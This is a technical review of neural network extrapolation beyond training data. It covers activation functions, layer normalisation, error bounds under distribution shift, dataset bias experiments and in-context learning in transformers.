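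Under some implicit biases, a network can extrapolate wrongly even when its training data cover all directions. Suppose that the data follow f(x) = x on [−1, 1], and that training finds the smallest weights that fit them in a network with no unpenalised linear term. The function ReLU(x + 1) − 1 fits the data with a weight penalty of 1, but it is constant to the left of −1. The line continued on both sides has a penalty of 2. If the network does have an unpenalised linear term, the whole line has zero penalty and is the unique minimiser. The same data therefore lead to different continuations, although both kinds of network can represent the correct one.

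When the target is nonlinear, building the right nonlinear step into the model can leave only a linear function to learn. Xu and colleagues use this idea to explain why graph neural networks, which process sets of connected items, can solve some problems on graphs much larger than those in their training data. When the architecture or the inputs already contained the nonlinear steps of an algorithm, such as one for finding shortest paths, the trained parts only had to extend linear functions beyond the training data. The designer has to know those steps in advance, as with the feature maps for sine waves.

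### Plateaus, waves and the shape of the activation function

Unlike ReLU networks, tanh networks level off for large inputs, so the tanh network that Aguilar and colleagues trained on sin x could not have continued the wave indefinitely. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* proves that the output of a fixed-size tanh network with several inputs approaches a constant as the input moves farther out in any given direction.

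A tanh network need not level off at the edge of the data. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, prove that its output approaches a constant exponentially fast as the input grows, but the rate depends on the weights. The unit tanh(0.01x) is still nearly linear at x = 10 and reaches only 76 percent of its final value at x = 100.

*Exactness at Inference* shows that a network's output can level off far from its value at the edge of the training data. A network with 64 sigmoid units, which are rescaled tanh units, learned x² on [−3, 3]. The target is 9 at both ends of that range, but the network's output kept rising outside it and levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The units levelled off at different distances, and nothing in the data required the two sides to match.

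A GELU network's behavior far from the data is harder to predict from the shape of a single unit. GELU, which many transformers use, is a smooth relative of the ReLU. It is defined as xΦ(x), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and it approaches x on the right and zero on the left. A network of these units can grow on both sides, because a unit with a negative input weight grows on the left instead. For example, GELU(x) + GELU(−x) is close to |x| far from zero.

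In a GELU network with 64 hidden units trained on x², 34 units had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones. The network's slope settled at 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left, so it returned about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, where the correct value is 40,000. Across widths from 4 to 128, 14 of 15 networks grew without limit on both sides. In the exception, every input weight was positive, so the left side flattened. Between −6 and 6, the GELU network still followed x² more closely than the ReLU and sigmoid networks did, so a good result just outside the data does not show that a model continues the function correctly farther out.

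Matching the activation function to the target helps a network extrapolate only under further conditions. Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks could extrapolate a tanh function if the training range was wide enough. Networks with quadratic units could extrapolate a quadratic function with two layers but failed with four, because stacking quadratic units produces polynomials of higher degree.

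Sine activations are an obvious choice for learning waves, but their many local minima make training difficult. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* introduced the snake activation, x + sin²(ax)/a, which keeps rising while it oscillates. Wide enough networks of snake units can approximate any continuous, piecewise-smooth periodic function on the whole real line. In a test on sin x with a = 10, a snake network continued the wave at the right frequency but with a slightly wrong height. Later tests of snake units showed that training does not always find the right frequency.

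For some targets, stable extrapolation can be guaranteed without an exact match. *Into the danger zone* (2026) derives how far polynomials and deep networks can extrapolate stably beyond the training domain, depending on how smooth the target is.

### Layer normalisation

Many modern networks, including transformers, contain layer normalisation, which rescales the signals in a layer to a standard average and spread. If an input becomes ten times larger, the normalised signals change much less. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) study infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence. They prove that one normalised layer anywhere in the network keeps the output, averaged over random initial weights, within a fixed bound at every input. In ReLU networks without normalisation, this average grows without limit for some training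 sets.

The guarantee depends on how training chooses the weights. Ziomek and colleagues prove that a network with layer normalisation can have weights that minimise the training loss but give arbitrarily large outputs far from the data. Training in the infinite-width limit avoids these weights, but the architecture alone does not rule them out.

They also trained ordinary networks with two layers of 128 ReLU units on samples from a sine wave, a straight line and a quadratic. Beyond the data, networks without normalisation continued the trend at its edge, while those with at least one normalised layer soon levelled off. Levelling off prevents extreme outputs, which could matter for a system that controls a robot arm, but it doesn't make the predictions correct. For the straight line, the networks that levelled off were wrong because the true function continues the trend.

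### Drift towards a constant prediction

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as image or text inputs become less like the training data, deep networks' predictions tend to move towards a constant. This constant is often close to the best prediction one could make without seeing the input, which is the average training output for squared error and the frequency of each class in the training data for a classifier trained with cross-entropy.

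The experiments covered convolutional networks and transformers on eight datasets, with three kinds of loss. The measure of unfamiliarity was how easily a simple model could learn to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. The more unfamiliar the inputs were, the closer the network's predictions generally came to the constant. Some networks predicted both a mean and a level of uncertainty, and the predicted uncertainty rose on unfamiliar inputs, so the drift is not just all outputs shrinking towards zero.

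Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to signals that weaken inside the network. Each layer multiplies its incoming signals by a weight matrix, and training aligns the matrix with the patterns that familiar inputs produce. Unfamiliar inputs match these patterns less well, so their signals shrink from layer to layer. The biases, which do not depend on the input, eventually dominate the output. When the researchers set the signal at a late layer to zero, the biases alone produced nearly the best constant prediction. The researchers also proved results that support this account for a simplified class of deep ReLU networks.

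Designers can use this to make a network cautious. Kang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict rewards of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same label earns −3.5 on average, so the best constant policy is to decline. Networks trained this way tended to decline more often on unfamiliar inputs.

The results are consistent with the straight-line theorems because the two sets of work mean different things by "beyond the data". Xu and colleagues let an input grow without limit along a fixed direction. Kang and colleagues rotated digits, added noise to photographs or replaced photographs with sketches, which changes the pattern in an input more than its overall size. *Exactness at Inference* adds that cross-entropy classifiers output probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, and that many of these networks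 contain normalisation. A regression network with few inputs and no normalisation has neither restriction.

The drift toward a constant prediction is a tendency with known exceptions. It did not occur for adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network, and Kang and colleagues cannot yet say exactly when or how strongly it will occur. Even when it does, the constant comes from the training outputs and contains no information about the right answer for the new input. An error can also be harder to notice when the prediction is a plausible average than when it is far too large.

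## Predicting error when the test distribution differs

A network may continue in a straight line or drift towards a constant outside its training data, but its error there also depends on the target function g. A sample from the training distribution P gives a good estimate of the mean squared error under P, but the model's users care about the error under the test distribution Q, from which their inputs will come. Several kinds of theorem bound the error under Q using the error under P, assuming that g is the same for both.

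### The density ratio

Let p and q be the densities of P and Q. Then

∫ (f(x) − g(x))² q(x) dx = ∫ (f(x) − g(x))² · (q(x)/p(x)) · p(x) dx.

The mean squared error under Q is therefore at most the mean squared error under P times the largest value of q/p. This density ratio, written dQ/dP in general, is also used in importance weighting. Its largest value measures coverage. It equals 1 if the two distributions are the same, and higher values mean worse coverage.

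For example, if P is uniform on [0, 1] and Q is uniform on [0.9, 1], the density on [0.9, 1] is 1 under P and 10 under Q. A model with a mean squared error of 0.001 under P therefore has a mean squared error of at most 0.01 under Q. It is exactly 0.01 if all the model's errors fall between 0.9 and 1, and zero if they all fall below 0.9.

If Q is uniform on [1, 2], p is zero where q is 1, so the ratio is infinite and the bound places no limit on the test error. The ratio is also infinite if Q is uniform on [0, 1.01], although 99 percent of the test inputs then come from the training range. The ratio can be unbounded even when P and Q have the same support. If P is a standard normal distribution and Q is P shifted by 1, the ratio is e^(x − ½), which grows without limit as x increases.

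Adding a little data from Q to the training set can fix this. If a share s of the training distribution comes from Q, then p is at least s · q everywhere, so the ratio q/p is at most 1/s. With 1 percent of the data from Q, the error under Q is at most 100 times the error under the training distribution.

The density ratio allows for every possible error function, including a spike where coverage is worst. Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026), in *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, restrict the error function f − g to a stated class. Their transfer coefficient is the largest ratio of mean squared error under Q to mean squared error under P within that class. For P uniform on [0, 1] and Q uniform on [1, 2], it takes these values:

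| Possible error functions | Transfer coefficient |
|---|---|
| Constants | 1 |
| Straight lines | 13.9 |
| Quadratics | 254 |
| Cubics | over 5,600 |
| All functions | infinite |

For combinations of fixed features, such as powers of x, the coefficient is the largest generalised eigenvalue of two matrices containing the average products of the features under Q and under P. Computing it requires inputs from both distributions but no labels. However, it is difficult to know whether the error function belongs to the class, because this is an assumption about the target in a region without training data.

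Wei and colleagues tested the approach on five physical systems that change behaviour at a critical point, such as a magnet at its critical temperature. They trained models on one side of the point and tested them on the other. On four of the systems, a standard neural network had relative errors of 23 to 40 percent, while polynomials and two kernel methods had errors of at most 12 percent. On the fifth, a heated fluid, the network predicted the temperatures best, because its output levelled off and the true profile hardly changed in the test region. The bound held for all five systems, although only one of the targets belonged exactly to the assumed polynomial class.

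### Distances between distributions

Other bounds add a penalty for the distance between P and Q. One common choice is the Wasserstein distance W₂, the smallest root mean squared distance over which one must move probability to turn P into Q. If the slope of f − g never exceeds S, moving an input by a distance r changes the error by at most S · r. It follows that

L²(Q) distance ≤ L²(P) distance + S · W₂(P, Q).

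Suppose that f and g each have slopes no steeper than 1, so S = 2, and that P is uniform on [0, 1]. The two kinds of bound then give very different answers:

| Q is uniform on | Largest density ratio | W₂ | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.9, 1] | 10 | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| [0, 1.01] | infinite | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| [1, 2] | infinite | 1 | 2 |

The additive bound works well for a small step outside the support but poorly when Q concentrates on a small part of the training range. *Into the danger zone* points out that the added term does not shrink when the model improves, so the bound is not very informative for large shifts. The assumption itself allows large errors, since two functions with slopes up to 1 that agree on [0, 1] can have a root mean squared difference of 1.15 on [1, 2].

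The problem grows with the number of inputs. If P is uniform on the d-dimensional unit cube and Q is uniform on a cube with sides 1 + δ, the distance between them is δ · √(d/3). Lengthening each side by 10 percent gives a distance of 0.06 with one input and 1 with 300 inputs.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that deals with models that must work on a different distribution from the one their labelled data came from. Its methods often also use unlabelled inputs from Q, which show where the model will have to make predictions but not the correct labels.

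Suppose P and Q have disjoint supports and a classifier must choose between two labels. The no-free-lunch argument then applies to inputs from Q. Reversing all their labels changes neither the labelled data from P nor the unlabelled data from Q, so no method can do better than guessing on both labellings, even with unlimited data of both kinds.

A small distance between P and Q doesn't by itself remove the difficulty. Suppose P is spread evenly over the points 0, 0.002, 0.004 and so on, and Q over the points halfway between them. The Wasserstein distance is only 0.001, but the labels at the points of Q could all be the opposite of those at the neighbouring points of P. Only a limit on how quickly the target varies rules this out.

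Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) write in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* that domain adaptation methods typically require data from the test distribution, assume that its support lies inside the training support, or assume a causal structure. Extreme value theory instead assumes that the tails of distributions approach standard shapes, so that moderately large observations provide information about larger ones.

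### When training on the test distribution is not best

These bounds limit the harm a mismatch can do, but they do not imply that training on Q is always best. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) derive a formula for the average test error of kernel regression, which also describes very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. The formula uses the kernel's eigenfunctions under P and the averages of their pairwise products under Q. A mismatch can raise or lower the error, depending on the target and the number of samples.

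A linear target gives a simple example. Suppose that test inputs vary equally in 120 directions and that the target depends on 60 of them, with 40 accounting for 99.5 percent of its variance. For noiseless data and almost no regularisation, the formula by Canatar and colleagues gives these shares of the target's variance that the model fails to predict:

| Directions in which training inputs vary | 40 samples | 60 samples | 120 samples |
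|---|---|---|---|
| All 120, as in the test | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| The 60 relevant ones | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| The 40 most important ones | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

With only 40 samples, learning the 40 important directions fully is better than learning all 120 partially. The density ratio for this training distribution is infinite because its inputs never vary in the other 80 directions, but those directions matter little for this particular target. With enough samples, this narrower distribution becomes the worse choice.

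Canatar and colleagues found a similar effect when they separated handwritten 8s from 9s. For a training set of 30 images, they calculated how often to sample each available image to minimise the average error on all of them. The best distribution favoured typical digits, close to the centre of their class, and also lowered the error of real networks with 2,000 units per layer. The best distribution for small training sets could be a poor choice for larger ones.

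The calculation is impractical because it requires the exact test distribution and, in this experiment, the labels of all the candidate images. It also relies on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous.

### The convex hull as a test of coverage

The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages. In two dimensions, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines interpolation as prediction inside the convex hull of the training inputs and extrapolation as prediction outside it.

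By this definition, nearly all prediction in high dimensions is extrapolation. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about N points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point from the same ball almost certainly falls inside their convex hull if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and outside it if N is below that threshold. For d = 100, the threshold is about 11 trillion points. In tests on three image collections, the share of test images inside the hull fell towards zero as the researchers used more pixels, long before they used the full image.

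The same happened with learned features. Balestriero and colleagues took random selections from the 512 features of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and computed the hull of a million training images. With 10 features, 90 percent of the test images were inside the hull, but this fell to 26 percent with 20 features and 1 percent with 30. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that, under this definition, generalising in high dimensions requires extrapolation even when the training and test distributions are the same.

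But in that case the density ratio is 1, which means perfect coverage. The hull criterion gives a different result because it ignores how close a new input is to the training data. For example, if 1,000 training inputs are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, any new input between two of them on the circle lies outside the hull, although it is within 0.0032 of a training input. The centre of the circle lies inside the hull, although it is 1 away from every training input. Similarly, the hull of Fan and Yezzi's outer training inputs, which lie below 0.1 and above 0.9, includes the entire gap where the data did not determine the jump's location.

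Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects that the hull should be measured in other coordinates, because images with thousands of pixels may vary along a curved surface with few dimensions. Bonnasse-Gahot trained autoencoders, networks that compress a signal into a few numbers and then reconstruct it, on the last hidden layer of image classifiers. This layer had 128 units, but four or eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifiers' accuracy. In these coordinates, most test images were inside the hull of the training images.

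Compression can also create this result artificially. Balestriero and colleagues used eight standard methods to compress the corners of a high-dimensional cube to two dimensions. No corner of the cube lies in the hull of the others, but after compression many appeared to lie among the rest. Bonnasse-Gahot checked that compression preserved the classifiers' accuracy, but compression can preserve accuracy without preserving the hull.

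The two papers disagree about which coordinates to use, but both conclude that whether a test point is inside the hull predicts accuracy poorly. Bonnasse-Gahot found that closeness to training examples predicts it better. An invertible change of coordinates can move a test point into or out of the hull without changing the information in the data. It can also change distances, but it doesn't change the density ratio at any point.

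### When extrapolation is stable

An accurate prediction outside the support requires a target that is regular enough for the data to constrain it there, and a model that does not magnify its small errors. Polynomials show how severe the magnification can be. The Chebyshev polynomial of degree n stays between −1 and 1 on [−1, 1], and for x above 1 it equals

(ζⁿ + ζ⁻ⁿ)/2, where ζ = x + √(x² − 1).

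The Chebyshev polynomial of degree n stays between −1 and 1 on [−1, 1], and no other polynomial with the same degree and bound gets larger at any x > 1. Its value there is (ζⁿ + ζ⁻ⁿ)/2, where ζ = x + √(x² − 1). At x = 1.25, ζ is 2, so the value for n = 10 is about 512. Two polynomials of degree 10 that differ by at most 0.001 on the training interval [−1, 1] can therefore differ by 0.5 at x = 1.25.

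Raising the degree improves the fit but also increases the magnification. For 1/(1 + x²), the best possible error on [−1, 1] shrinks roughly as 2.41⁻ⁿ, while the magnification at x = 1.25 grows as 2ⁿ. Their product still shrinks, but each additional correct digit requires raising the degree by about 12, which makes the prediction about 5,000 times as sensitive to noise. At x = √2, the magnification also grows as 2.41ⁿ, so raising the degree no longer reduces the product. This is consistent with the limit that Demanet and Townsend found for this function.

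In *Into the danger zone*, completed in September 2026, Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang prove that target functions with many inputs can avoid this trade-off if they are smooth enough. The training inputs are drawn uniformly from a cube where every coordinate lies between −1 and 1. The test inputs can follow any distribution on a larger box, where coordinate i runs from −ωᵢ to ωᵢ.

The target must extend smoothly to complex inputs and stay bounded there. For each coordinate, a number bᵢ describes how limited this extension is, with smaller values for smoother coordinates, and a budget ε limits the extension in all coordinates together. The main condition is

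Σ bᵢ · (ζ(ωᵢ)^(2/p − 1) − 1) < ε,

for some p between 0 and 1. The terms bᵢ · ζ(ωᵢ)^(2/p − 1) must also shrink fast enough as i increases. Given m noiseless samples, the largest error anywhere in the box then falls as m^−(1/p − 1), apart from logarithmic factors.

For p = ½, the error falls almost as fast as 1/m. If every side of the box reaches 1.25, the condition requires ε to be more than 7 times the sum of the bᵢ, or about 17 times if the sides reach 1.5. If later coordinates are increasingly smooth, the box can extend further and further in those coordinates, without limit.

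The proof controls magnification by choosing which polynomial terms to use. If the k terms are chosen suitably, two polynomials built from them at an L²(P) distance of 1 differ by at most √k anywhere in the box. With a single input, the error would then no longer shrink exponentially. For a box extending to 1.25 and k = 1,000, for example, the degree would be limited to about 5. With many inputs of decreasing importance, the useful terms mostly have low degrees anyway. For boxes with equal sides, the error then shrinks at the same rate as inside the training cube, which the paper calls a "blessing of high dimensionality".

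Unlike bounds based on density ratios or distances, the guarantee does not require P and Q to overlap or be close. It is still sensitive to noise. For p = ½ and ignoring constants, errors of up to 10⁻⁶ in each training output limit the guaranteed accuracy to about 10⁻⁴.

The same rate holds for a family of tanh networks, but their hidden weights can take only certain values, chosen so that the networks imitate polynomials. The network design also depends on the size of the test box. Finding the best polynomial in the theorem would generally take too much computation because it requires solving a huge number of least-squares problems.

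Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang trained ordinary tanh networks with 15 hidden layers of 150 units each, and gave them no information about the test box. Two of the target functions were standard formulas for an electrical circuit and a piston.

| | Circuit | Piston |
|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 6 | 7 |
| Side of the test box, relative to the cube | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Share of test inputs outside the cube | 79% | 91% |
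| Error on the training cube | m^−0.40 | m^−0.44 |
| Error on the test box | m^−0.19 | m^−0.21 |

Ten times as many samples from the cube reduced the circuit error by a factor of about 2.5 on the cube and 1.5 on the larger box. Extrapolation was harder but improved steadily. For a smooth function of 32 inputs, polynomial fits kept improving on boxes with sides of 1.6 and 1.8, although the theory guarantees this only for sides up to about 1.34. The theory's limit may therefore be stricter than necessary, but results for a few functions do not show what happens in the worst case.

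### Whether generalisation requires the exact mechanism

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues are much more pessimistic about fitted models in *Exactness at Inference*. They argue that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes something structurally equivalent to the mechanism that generated the data, meaning that its parts and operations correspond to the mechanism's, so that the two agree on every admissible input. A program that squares its input is equivalent to the mechanism x². A ReLU network can be equivalent to the mechanism |x|, but not to x², however small its training error.

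One argument for the thesis is that small errors can grow large over a long chain of computation. If each of 20 steps doubles the error it receives and adds an error of 0.0001, the final error can reach about 105, whereas exact steps would add no error to the chain.

Rocha and colleagues also tested networks on sin(x² + y²), using 1,200 training points at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the origin and test points at distances of 2.2 to 4. A search through simple formulas recovered the target exactly. Because the formula repeats whenever u = x² + y² increases by 2π, the training data already contain the answers for about 56 percent of the test points. For example, u = 7.5 gives the same value as u = 1.22. These test points were farther from the training data, on average, than the remaining ones, so distance does not always show whether a test point's value can be worked out from the training data.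 An ensemble of six networks had large errors on both groups, 4.43 and 4.21, although the target stays between −1 and 1.

The search succeeded because its building blocks included the sine function. Without it, the search returned a wrong formula, though one that fit visibly poorly. The training data covered only 61 percent of a period, so the claim that the function repeats came from the chosen formula rather than from the data. Rocha and colleagues argue more generally that in current systems people usually supply the structure that makes exact generalisation possible.

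Sometimes the data can determine a mechanism once its general form is assumed. In *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026) study training data in which only one input is active at a time, such as the effects of single drugs, and predict the effects of combinations. This is ordinarily impossible, because x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + x₂ + 5x₁x₂ are equal whenever one input is zero. Šola and colleagues assume that inputs interact through functions such as h(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + noise), and that the response either only rises or only falls as the noise increases. The noise then shifts the argument of h beyond the values that single inputs produce, so the spread of the responses reveals the shape of h. They prove that, under further conditions, the data determine the responses to all combinations within the range of the single inputs. Their proof does not work if the noise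 is added after h.

Rocha and colleagues say that their thesis is not a theorem and list findings that would refute it. One is that a model's generalisation outside the training distribution improves with data or parameters "at a rate that does not vanish", even though the model cannot represent the mechanism exactly. *Into the danger zone* appears to contain such a case. The tanh networks in its theorem are not structurally equivalent to most of the targets, but their error throughout the larger box falls towards zero as a fixed power of the number of samples.

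The theorem contradicts the thesis for sufficiently smooth targets if "generalises" means reaching any desired accuracy on a bounded region outside the data. A defender of the thesis could correctly reply that the theorem uses a larger network for each larger sample, that each network still has some error, and that the theorem guarantees nothing beyond the box. The remaining disagreement is about the meaning of "generalises", and the thesis is almost true by definition if the word requires exact agreement at any distance.

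## Evidence from image classifiers and transformers

According to the account given so far, the training loss determines a function only where there are data, and architecture and training determine the rest. This is hard to check on the models most people use, because nobody can plot the support or density of the training distribution for photographs or text. Many results also fit the account without testing it, because it is compatible with both good and bad performance on unfamiliar inputs. An experiment tests the account only if some possible outcome would count against it.

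### Retraining on selected photographs

Fan and Yezzi trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, then ranked the training pictures it classified correctly by its confidence in the right label, and those it misclassified by its confidence in the wrong label. They took a quarter, a half or three quarters of the pictures from the top or bottom of each ranking, which gave four training sets of each size. They retrained the network 50 times on each set and measured its average accuracy on ordinary test pictures, where random guessing gives 10 percent.

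| Correctly classified pictures | Misclassified pictures | Quarter | Half | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | Low confidence | 53.61% | 65.78% | 70.81% |
| High confidence | High confidence | 51.49% | 60.48% | 70.85% |
| Low confidence | Low confidence | 27.12% | 52.16% | 68.76% |
| Low confidence | High confidence | 19.26% | 41.07% | 60.55% |

The best quarter of the pictures gave higher accuracy than the worst half. If accuracy depended only on the number of pictures, the four rows would be the same, so the result shows that the choice of pictures also matters, though this was an easy test to pass. The result is weaker evidence about density, because the selection changed more than where the inputs lay. Pictures that a network gets confidently wrong are probably often ambiguous, and a few may have wrong labels. Choosing pictures by their content instead of by the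 network's answers would be a cleaner experiment.

Fan and Yezzi also concluded that confidently misclassified pictures become more valuable than other misclassified pictures once the training set is large. The table hardly supports this. The relevant difference, between 70.85 and 70.81 percent, is smaller than its standard error of about 0.08 points, and in the sets with low-confidence pictures, the confidently misclassified ones still lowered accuracy by 8 points.

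In another experiment they added an eleventh class of random noise, with five noise images for every photograph. The test set contained no noise, but accuracy rose for 11 of the 12 training sets, usually by less than 2 points and at most by 4.65. It rose from 53.61 to 55.27 percent for the best quarter and from 19.26 to 21.32 percent for the worst. For the remaining set it fell from 41.07 to 40.82 percent.

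The noise images lie far from any photograph. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, they would not change how the network classifies photographs. The gain must therefore come from the limits of real training, and the noise images could obviously have affected the classification of photographs through the weights that the two kinds of image share. But the account does not predict that accuracy should rise. Images of a single solid colour lowered it, and so did a mixture of several kinds of noise. The extra images may also have helped simply by changing the course of training, so this result is consistent with the account but does not confirm it.

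### Telling datasets apart

A classifier can estimate how two image distributions differ even when nobody can write down either one. Suppose it sees equal numbers of pictures from P and Q and must say which distribution each came from. The ideal classifier assigns picture x to Q with probability

s(x) = q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

so s/(1 − s) is the density ratio q/p. If P and Q are the same, no classifier can beat guessing on new pictures.

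In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros trained a linear classifier to identify which of 12 image collections a picture came from, a task they called "Name That Dataset". The classifier used hand-designed image features and was trained on 1,000 pictures from each collection. It was right for 39 percent of new pictures, compared with 8 percent for guessing. On pictures from five collections, cropped to show only cars, it was right 61 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. One collection tended to show cars from the side, and another had many racing cars.

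They then trained car classifiers on one collection each and tested them on the others. The classifiers averaged 53.4 percent on their own collections and 27.5 percent on the others. This drop has several possible causes. Some collections are easier than others, and a classifier trained on ImageNet to recognise people scored higher on the other collections than on ImageNet. People who label different collections may also disagree about what belongs in a category, in which case the target changes as well as the inputs.

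Another of their experiments isolates the effect of coverage better. They tested each classifier on pictures of cars or people from the collection it was trained on, but drew the pictures without them from all the collections. For three popular collections, detection performance fell by about 20 percent. The classifiers had learned to separate cars from the other pictures in one collection, and they mistook some unfamiliar backgrounds for cars. This experiment tests whether errors depend on which inputs the training data cover, but the classifiers were linear, and a small model can depend on its training distribution for other reasons.

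Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test of identifying which dataset an image came from, using modern networks and three large internet datasets (YFCC, CC and DataComp). After training on a million images from each, a network identified the source of 84.7 percent of new images. Random guessing would score 33.3 percent, and 20 machine learning researchers averaged 45.4 percent. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4 percent.

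The control experiment used three sets drawn at random from a single collection. Networks could memorise which picture belonged to which set when the sets were small, but they classified new pictures correctly only a third of the time. The high accuracy on the real collections therefore shows that their distributions differ.

A network's ability to tell which collection a picture came from does not show how the collections differ. Liu and He blurred the pictures, added noise and reduced the resolution, and accuracy mostly stayed above 75 percent. They inferred that the networks used more than low-level traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) dispute this in *What Are We Really Measuring?*. The collections contain pictures of different original sizes, and resizing a picture to a standard size leaves faint marks that depend on its original size.

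To test this, they gave trained networks meaningless computer-generated textures. When the textures were 100 pixels wide, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned 75 to 83 percent of them to DataComp. They also shrank all the training pictures to 112 pixels before enlarging them to the usual 224, which hides some of the marks. Accuracy fell from about 85 to about 70 percent.

Saleknia and Sabokrou then grouped the pictures by content, using the features of a network trained without labels, and compared the groups with the collections. The match was only 46.95 percent, and they concluded that the collections differ little in content. That conclusion is too strong, because a linear classifier on the same features identified the right collection 66.91 percent of the time. The features therefore contained information about the source, although it was not what most separated the pictures.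 Some of this information could be traces of resizing. The size of the difference in content remains uncertain, but 84.7 percent is a poor measure of it.

A large density ratio can therefore be harmless, because only differences that affect the network's errors matter. If two collections differed only in their resizing marks, the ratio between them could be enormous, but a network that ignored the marks would do equally well on both.

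Liu and He measured this more directly by training networks on one collection and testing them on another. The task was contrastive learning, in which a network learns without labels to match altered versions of the same picture. Every network in this comparison saw the same total number of pictures, and lower losses are better:

| Training pictures | Loss on YFCC | Loss on LAION | Average over six collections |
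|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC only | 1.761 | 2.764 | 2.251 |
| LAION only | 2.332 | 1.779 | 2.022 |
| CC only | 1.971 | 1.874 | 1.912 |
| One sixth from each collection | 1.940 | 1.847 | 1.871 |

On each of the six collections, the network trained on that collection alone did best. The network trained on the mixture had the lowest average loss, and on LAION it removed most of the disadvantage of training on YFCC. This experiment widens the coverage while holding the number of pictures fixed, which Fan and Yezzi's work did not do. The mixture helped, so dataset bias is not intrinsic in the sense that coverage cannot reduce it. The density ratio of any one collection to the mixture is at most 6, whereas the ratio between two separate collections may be infinite.

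### Learning a function from a prompt

Transformers offer a sharper test, because researchers can choose the training distribution themselves. In in-context learning, a trained model receives examples of a task in its prompt and applies the pattern to a new input without any change to its weights. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, turned this into a well-defined problem. Each prompt has the form

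x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …, xₖ, f(xₖ), x,

and the transformer must predict f(x). Every training prompt uses a new function f, drawn at random from a chosen distribution. The transformer is still a single function, but its input is now a whole prompt, and its training data amount to a distribution over functions. TabPFN, which could not continue a sine wave when given x alone, also reads its examples in this way.

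Garg and colleagues used linear functions w · x with 20 inputs, and drew the weights w and the inputs from normal distributions. They scaled the error so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares, the best possible method here, has no error from 20 examples onwards.

The transformer could not have reached this accuracy by memorising training functions. It saw 32 million of them, but even the one closest to a new function would typically have an error of about 0.2. The transformer had learned a procedure for fitting a line. This is still generalisation inside the training support, since a normal distribution covers every possible w.

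Garg and colleagues tested the transformer far from its training data by changing the scale of the numbers. After 40 examples, its error was 0.028 when they tripled the weights w and 0.58 when they tripled the inputs. Both changes triple the correct answers, and both produce prompts that almost certainly would not appear in training, so the density of the training data alone cannot explain the difference.

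A simplified transformer suggests a reason. In the version that Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, analyse, the main part of the prediction is

x · Γ · (average of yᵢxᵢ over the examples),

where yᵢ = f(xᵢ) and Γ is a matrix fixed by training. For inputs with variance 1, the average is close to w when there are many examples, so Γ can be roughly the identity matrix. Tripling w triples the average and the prediction, as it should. Tripling the inputs makes the average about 9w, and the prediction becomes nine times too large. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) likewise found that a simplified transformer fails when the distribution of inputs shifts, and that larger transformers cope better, especially if their training prompts vary in this respect. The form of the model can thus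 extend it correctly in one direction and wrongly in another, as it did for ReLU networks.

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained transformers on mixtures of function classes. A transformer trained on both straight lines and sine waves identified which kind a prompt contained and continued it well. When the prompt came from a weighted sum of a line and a wave, its predictions were erratic unless one part dominated. Such sums are outside the training support, so erratic predictions are consistent with the account, but accurate ones would have been too.

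Their experiment on rare functions comes closer to testing the effect of density. The training waves had an average frequency of 1, and only about 100 of a billion had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The transformer handled moderately rare frequencies well but failed on extremely rare ones, although the training distribution gave all of them some probability. High frequencies are also harder to identify from a few examples, so rarity may not be the only cause of the failures.

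### How many tasks, and how varied

In the study by Garg and colleagues, 10,000 different functions were enough for the transformer to learn the general procedure. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) investigated how many functions are needed. They varied the number of distinct linear functions, or tasks, while keeping the total number of training prompts fixed.

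If the training tasks form a finite list, a Bayesian rule achieves the lowest possible training loss. It compares the prompt with each task on the list and averages the tasks' predictions, weighted by how well each task fits. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like this rule and failed on new tasks. Above a threshold, near 2,900 tasks for small models, it could solve new tasks as well because it departed from the loss-minimising rule.

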